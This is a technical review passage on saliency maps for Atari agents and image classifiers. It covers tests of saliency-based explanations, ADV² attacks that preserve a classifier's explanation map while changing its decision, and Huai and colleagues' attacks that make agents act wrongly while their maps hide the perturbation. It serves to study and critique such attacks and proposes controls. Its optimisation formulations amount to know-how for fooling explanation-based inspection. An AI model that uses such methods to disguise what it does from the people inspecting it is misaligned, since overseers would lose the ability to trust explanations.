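In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first looked at how researchers use saliency maps of agents. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers, and only three were supported by further experiments. One claim, that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but mistakes it for an enemy, is hard to test because it is unclear what observation would refute it. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the claims, including an explanation of the winning shot in Pong. They did not test these claims separately, and their experiment with hint pixels tested the mapping method.

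Atrey and colleagues wanted claims that an experiment could refute. A claim should specify the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that follows. In Breakout, one such claim would be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

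To test this, they used ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. The game draws the altered frame by its usual rules, whereas it would never draw a blurred one. They started with a frame where the blur-based map of an agent trained with A2C highlighted the tunnel, a gap in the wall. If the agent recognises tunnels, the saliency should move when the tunnel moves. They mirrored the wall from left to right, then also mirrored the ball and paddle to keep all the relative positions the same. The saliency pattern did not move with the tunnel in either case. When they slid the wall sideways, the saliency on the tunnel weakened as the tunnel moved left and strengthened as it moved right. The strong saliency in the original frame therefore depended on where the tunnel was, not just on its presence.

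This is good evidence that this agent has no general concept of tunnels. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went. A network can use different weights for the left and right sides of the screen, so it could aim at both tunnels and still produce different saliency maps. Counting how often the agent hit the ball into the moved tunnel would have tested aiming directly.

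### The score display and the enemies in Amidar

The second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, possibly because the agent had memorised a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000.

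All four changes affected the reward over time, usually because the agent died early, and the changes that made the score jump around did clear damage. But the saliency of the display stayed close to its normal course each time. The map correctly highlighted a region that matters to the agent, but its intensity did not show which changes to that region would do harm.

Atrey and colleagues also correlated the change in saliency with the change in reward. For object-based maps, the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. They describe all but one of these as insignificant in the main text, but list three of the four as highly significant in the appendix. The p-values mean little because they correspond to 1,000 independent observations, one per time step, while accumulated reward at each step depends on all the steps before it. The size of the correlations is more informative. The largest for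 any of the three mapping methods was 0.29, so changes in saliency accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in the change in reward.

The third test concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object-based saliency rose with distance for one of the five enemies and fell with distance for another. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations between distance and saliency were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

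In the blur-based maps, each of the five enemies was more salient when it was closer during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation in ordinary play, which is too strong a claim. But when they moved the enemies, only one of the five correlations was statistically significant, at −0.13. Perhaps enemies come close mainly in parts of the board where saliency is high for other reasons. An observer who only watched the agent play could easily have concluded that it had learned to look out for nearby enemies.

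### What a map can support

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses about an agent but cannot explain its behaviour without further tests. Their experiments, on one kind of agent and two games, show that a plausible explanation based on these maps can fail, but not how often this happens. Such explanations therefore need to be tested before anyone relies on them.

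The same limit applies to the IS. If an attack on the Breakout agent has an IS of 0.8 with a mask over the tunnel, then 64% of the perturbation's squared length lies where blurring changes the network's output, but this does not mean that the attack works by spoiling the agent's aim at the tunnel. The score also does not measure harm. The four changes to Amidar's display would all have an IS of 1 with a mask that covers the display, because they lie entirely inside it, but their effects on reward differed.

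Claims about an attack can be tested in the same way. Huang and colleagues' fake ball in Pong suggests that the agent follows the wrong ball. If so, drawing the fake ball higher should make the paddle move higher, and replacing it with an equally bright square should have less effect. This test doesn't require a high IS, and it would still be needed if the IS were high.

The maps can reasonably be defended, because an occlusion map records how the output responds when someone changes certain pixels, and an observation attack also changes pixels without changing the game. Atrey and colleagues themselves put both mainly in one category, distortion. If the question is only where the network is sensitive to altered pixels, a pixel-based map is closer to the attack than an experiment that moves the game's bricks. The map can be accurate about this sensitivity even if someone's interpretation of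 it is wrong. It can also be accurate about features that influence an agent's actions but bring no reward, which reward-matching maps leave out.

Even this narrower reading depends on how the map changes the pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of mapping methods, argue that a map has a clear meaning only relative to choices such as what replaces a missing feature. One of their examples is $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, where setting $x$ to zero changes the output by 0.993 but the gradient is only 0.034. An occlusion map would mark this input as very important, and a gradient map would hardly mark it. The gradient is more accurate for an attacker who can change $x$ by at most 0.01, because the output can change by only about 0.0003, while occlusion is more accurate for an attacker who can erase an object. A mask for the IS should therefore come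 from changes similar in size to those of the attack.

### Fooling a classifier and its map together

So far, the maps were honest records of a network's response, whatever people made of them. An attacker can also design a perturbation with the map in mind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, did this for image classifiers. Their attack, ADV², looks for an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ assigns to a chosen class $c_t$ and for which the mapping method $g$ produces a chosen map $m_t$:

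$$\min_x\ \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x),c_t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert g(x)-m_t\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The first term is small when the classifier is confident in the wrong class, and the second is small when the map looks the way the attacker wants. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. In the main experiments, $m_t$ was the map of the unaltered image $x_0$, so that a person checking the explanation would notice nothing unusual. The attacker needs full access to both the classifier and the mapping method.

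Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs on two classifiers with four mapping methods: plain gradients, class activation maps (CAM), a network trained to predict the map (RTS), and a method that searches for the most important region of each image separately (MASK). ADV² fooled the classifiers in at least 96% of cases, about as often as an ordinary PGD attack, which always succeeded.

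They measured the change in the map in two ways. The $L_1$ measure is the average absolute difference per pixel between the benign map and the adversarial one. The overlap measure is intersection over union, computed after a threshold turns each map into a region. They counted a map as plausible if its overlap with the benign map was above 0.5. These are the results for ResNet-50 with two of the methods:

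| Mapping method | $L_1$ difference, PGD → ADV² | Overlap, PGD → ADV² |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.21 → 0.65 |
| RTS | 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.29 → 0.93 |

Two equally large regions with an overlap of 0.65 share 79% of their area. Two unrelated regions that each cover 30% of an image would have an overlap of about 0.18. The overlap under ADV² was above 0.5 for all four methods, and above 0.62 when the researchers attacked a classifier of skin lesions.

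The $L_1$ measure is easier to misread. If two maps each mark 1% of the pixels with a value of 1 and have none of these pixels in common, their difference is only 0.02. A small difference between sparse maps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much they overlap.

ADV² perturbations designed to preserve one kind of map often failed to preserve another, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest using several mapping methods together as a defence. An attacker who knows all the methods could add a term for each one to the attack's objective, which would make the search harder but not necessarily impossible.

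### Why small changes can move a map

Gradient maps were hard for ADV² to change in networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network is linear within each small region of the input space, so the gradient is constant there and gives the search no information about how to change it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues solved this by using a smooth approximation of the ReLU's slope during the search.

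The same geometry makes gradient maps fragile. If a unit outputs $10\max(0,x-0.5)$, raising $x$ from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the output only from 0 to 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 10. A perturbation that crosses many such boundaries can greatly alter the map while barely affecting the decision.

Sarpong and Commey state the general result for standard gradient-based maps, including Grad-CAM. For typical inputs, there is a perturbation $\delta$ no larger than $\epsilon$ that changes the output by an amount of order $\epsilon$ at most but changes the map $\phi$ substantially:

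$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|=O(\epsilon),\qquad \lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert\ge C$$

They take this from constructions by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, and give no proof of their own. They add that $C$ can be arbitrarily large, which cannot hold for the plain gradients of one fixed ReLU network, because it has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many gradients. The relevant claim here is the weaker one, that a change too small to affect the decision can substantially change the map.

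Occlusion maps have a related weakness, even though they do not use gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a model by querying it with altered inputs. A model that discriminates on real data can still get harmless-looking explanations if it behaves differently on the altered inputs. Blurred game frames also do not occur in normal play, so someone who supplies a trained agent could in principle make it respond to them differently.

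### Preserving the maps of both labels

Xu and colleagues argue that hiding an attack from CAM may be harder than ADV² suggests. ADV² preserves the map of the predicted class, which is the true label before the attack and the target label afterwards. Xu and colleagues had found that ordinary attacks change the maps of both labels, and they propose checking both maps.

For CAM, the arithmetic partly supports them, because the cells of a class's map add up to its score. Suppose the true label $t_0$ leads the target $t$ by a gap $m$ on the clean image. A successful attack has to close this gap, so the changes $\Delta M$ in the two maps must satisfy

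$$\sum_{u,v}|\Delta M_{t_0}(u,v)|+\sum_{u,v}|\Delta M_t(u,v)|\ \ge\ m.$$

An attack therefore cannot change the decision and leave both maps exactly as they were. This constraint does not apply if the attack preserves only the predicted class's map. If the target's map after the attack equals the true label's map before it, the target gets the true label's old score.

However, the required change can be small. Two maps of 7 × 7 cells have 98 cells, so a gap of 5 requires an average change of at least 0.05 per cell, and a gap of 0.1 requires only 0.001. The change may also be invisible in a picture. If an attack halves every cell of the true label's map and doubles every cell of the target's, scores of 10 and 4 become 5 and 8. This flips the decision but keeps each map's shape, so scaling each map to its own maximum, or marking its top 30% of cells, will show no difference. Xu and colleagues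 scaled their four maps by the largest value among all of them, which would reveal such a change.

The evidence does not show how well checking both maps would work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed that an attack can preserve one map, and Xu and colleagues showed that two maps change under attacks that are not designed to evade detection. Xu and colleagues offered their argument as a suggestion and did not build an attack designed to preserve both maps. The constraint is probably weaker for agents, because their action values are often close together, which makes the gap $m$ small. It also applies exactly only to networks with the pooling step that CAM needs, which many agents lack.

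### Attacks on the explanations of agents

Huai, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe their study, *Malicious Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Interpretations*, as the first to bring this kind of attack to reinforcement learning. Their first attacker knows the agent's network and can alter its observations but not its weights. The attacker must use the same perturbation $\delta$ in every frame and confine it to a small region $M$. The attacker tries to make the agent take wrong actions at many steps while the map highlights some other part of the screen.

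Unlike most attacks on agents, this one is also meant to leave the return nearly unchanged, because a collapse in the score would give it away. Huai and colleagues solve the problem in two stages. They first compute the perturbation from a recorded episode:

$$\min_\delta\ \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big[\pi(\tilde s_t,a_t)+\lambda\exp\big(I(\tilde s_t,\tilde a_t)\circ M\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

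Here $\tilde s_t$ is the altered observation, $a_t$ is the agent's normal action and $\tilde a_t$ is its action under attack. The first term lowers the agent's preference for its normal action, and the second lowers the values of the map $I$ inside the altered region. In the second stage, the attacker uses the perturbation at the steps where the action values vary least between actions, since a wrong action there should reduce the return only slightly.

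The experiments used A3C and DQN agents in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The perturbation covered a 40 × 40 pixel square in the top left corner, roughly a quarter of the screen, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.12. That is about 31 of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image, which is not subtle, although Huai and colleagues say that smaller values are possible. When they attacked the 10% of steps with the lowest variance in action values, the agents earned about as much reward as without an attack. Attacking the 10% with the highest variance caused the largest losses of reward in all three games.

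The paper's theory does not explain this result. Its bounds on lost reward compare the normal environment with one where the transitions, and in one version the rewards, depend on the altered state. In the bound for a limited number of steps, the agent still takes its normal action. An observation attack instead changes the agent's action and leaves the environment unchanged.

The evidence that the attack fools the map is much weaker than the evidence on reward. It consists of one Pong frame, in which a perturbation of 20 × 20 pixels in the corner changed the agent's move from down to up, and the gradient-based map did not highlight that corner. Huai and colleagues do not show the map for a perturbation computed without the second term, so we cannot tell whether that term kept the map from highlighting the corner.

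If the attack works as intended, its IS on the attacked frame's map would be near zero, even though the perturbation causes the wrong action. A mask from the clean frame is safer because a perturbation at test time cannot change it. The removal test behind the promotion-suppression ratio (PSR) is safer still because it does not use a map. In the Pong example, restoring the clean corner would make the agent move down again.

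Huai and colleagues' second attacker changes the agent rather than its inputs, as could happen when a user downloads a trained agent from someone else. The attacker keeps training a DQN agent with an extra penalty on the saliency of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original network. The altered agents earned rewards close to those of the originals. In Pong, with $k$ set to 706 of the 7,056 pixels, only about 10% of the original top 706 pixels were still in the top 706 after the attack.

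Two random selections of this size would overlap by the same amount, so the new map is almost no help in predicting the old one. It is less clear how much of the change came from the penalty, because Beylier and colleagues found that saliency also shifts during ordinary training, and Huai and colleagues do not report the overlap after the same amount of extra training without the penalty. This attack is still the more serious one for the IS, because it also changes the maps of clean frames.

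### Controls for a study of attacked agents

Most of these doubts have simple remedies. A study that uses saliency to explain attacks on agents should first repeat its measurements with random perturbations of the same size and region. These give a baseline score for the IS and show how much the saliency map shifts under any disturbance. Huai and colleagues include no such control. *ARB4WM* measures how random noise affects return, but it compares saliency only between clean frames and its five attacks. Gleave and colleagues did include a random opponent when they compared how different opponents affect the victim's activations.

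The second control is to use several mapping methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The IS may be less affected, because Xu and colleagues found that three kinds of map gave similar scores on classifiers. But disagreement between methods is informative only if they explain the same thing, so a fair comparison uses the same output, region size and replacement for missing pixels. Huai and colleagues used two mapping methods, but only one in each experiment. Korkmaz's KMAP and HMAP both set single pixels to zero, so both miss whatever that method cannot detect.

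In a third check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed for classifiers, the researcher replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image or the structure of the network, not what the network has learned. According to Sarpong and Commey, plain gradients passed this test and a method called guided backpropagation failed it. Passing is necessary but does not prove that a map is useful.

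For the IS, the researcher would keep the attack on the trained agent fixed and take only the mask from the randomised network. If the score were 0.65 with the trained network's map and 0.63 with the randomised one, the perturbation would probably follow visible edges or bright objects, which any convolutional network would respond to. A researcher could then learn little about this agent from the score. Huai and colleagues did not run this check.

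Studies also need many frames, from many episodes and more than one trained agent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a hundred frames from one rally provide much less evidence than a hundred independent frames. Testing more than one agent is necessary because separately trained agents can have different weaknesses, as Corsi and colleagues found. Korkmaz's KMAP averages cover ten episodes per agent, and Huai and colleagues compared the maps of their poisoned agents on up to 99 states. The maps in *ARB4WM* come from a single frame, as do those for Huai and colleagues' first attack.

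The last control is to report how the measure correlates with lost return. Huai and colleagues report return and saliency separately, as does *ARB4WM*, and Korkmaz's KMAP study does not report return under attack. Atrey and colleagues come closest with their Amidar correlations, but they changed the display themselves instead of studying computed attacks.

Such a correlation should be computed over perturbations of the same size, because larger ones may both change the map more and do more harm without any closer link between the two. Each episode should count as one observation, and ten are too few. A correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.14 across ten episodes, but well below 0.001 across 50. The attacks also have to differ in how much harm they do. Attacks like Huai and colleagues' are designed to keep the return intact, so a study of them would have almost no loss for any measure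 to predict.
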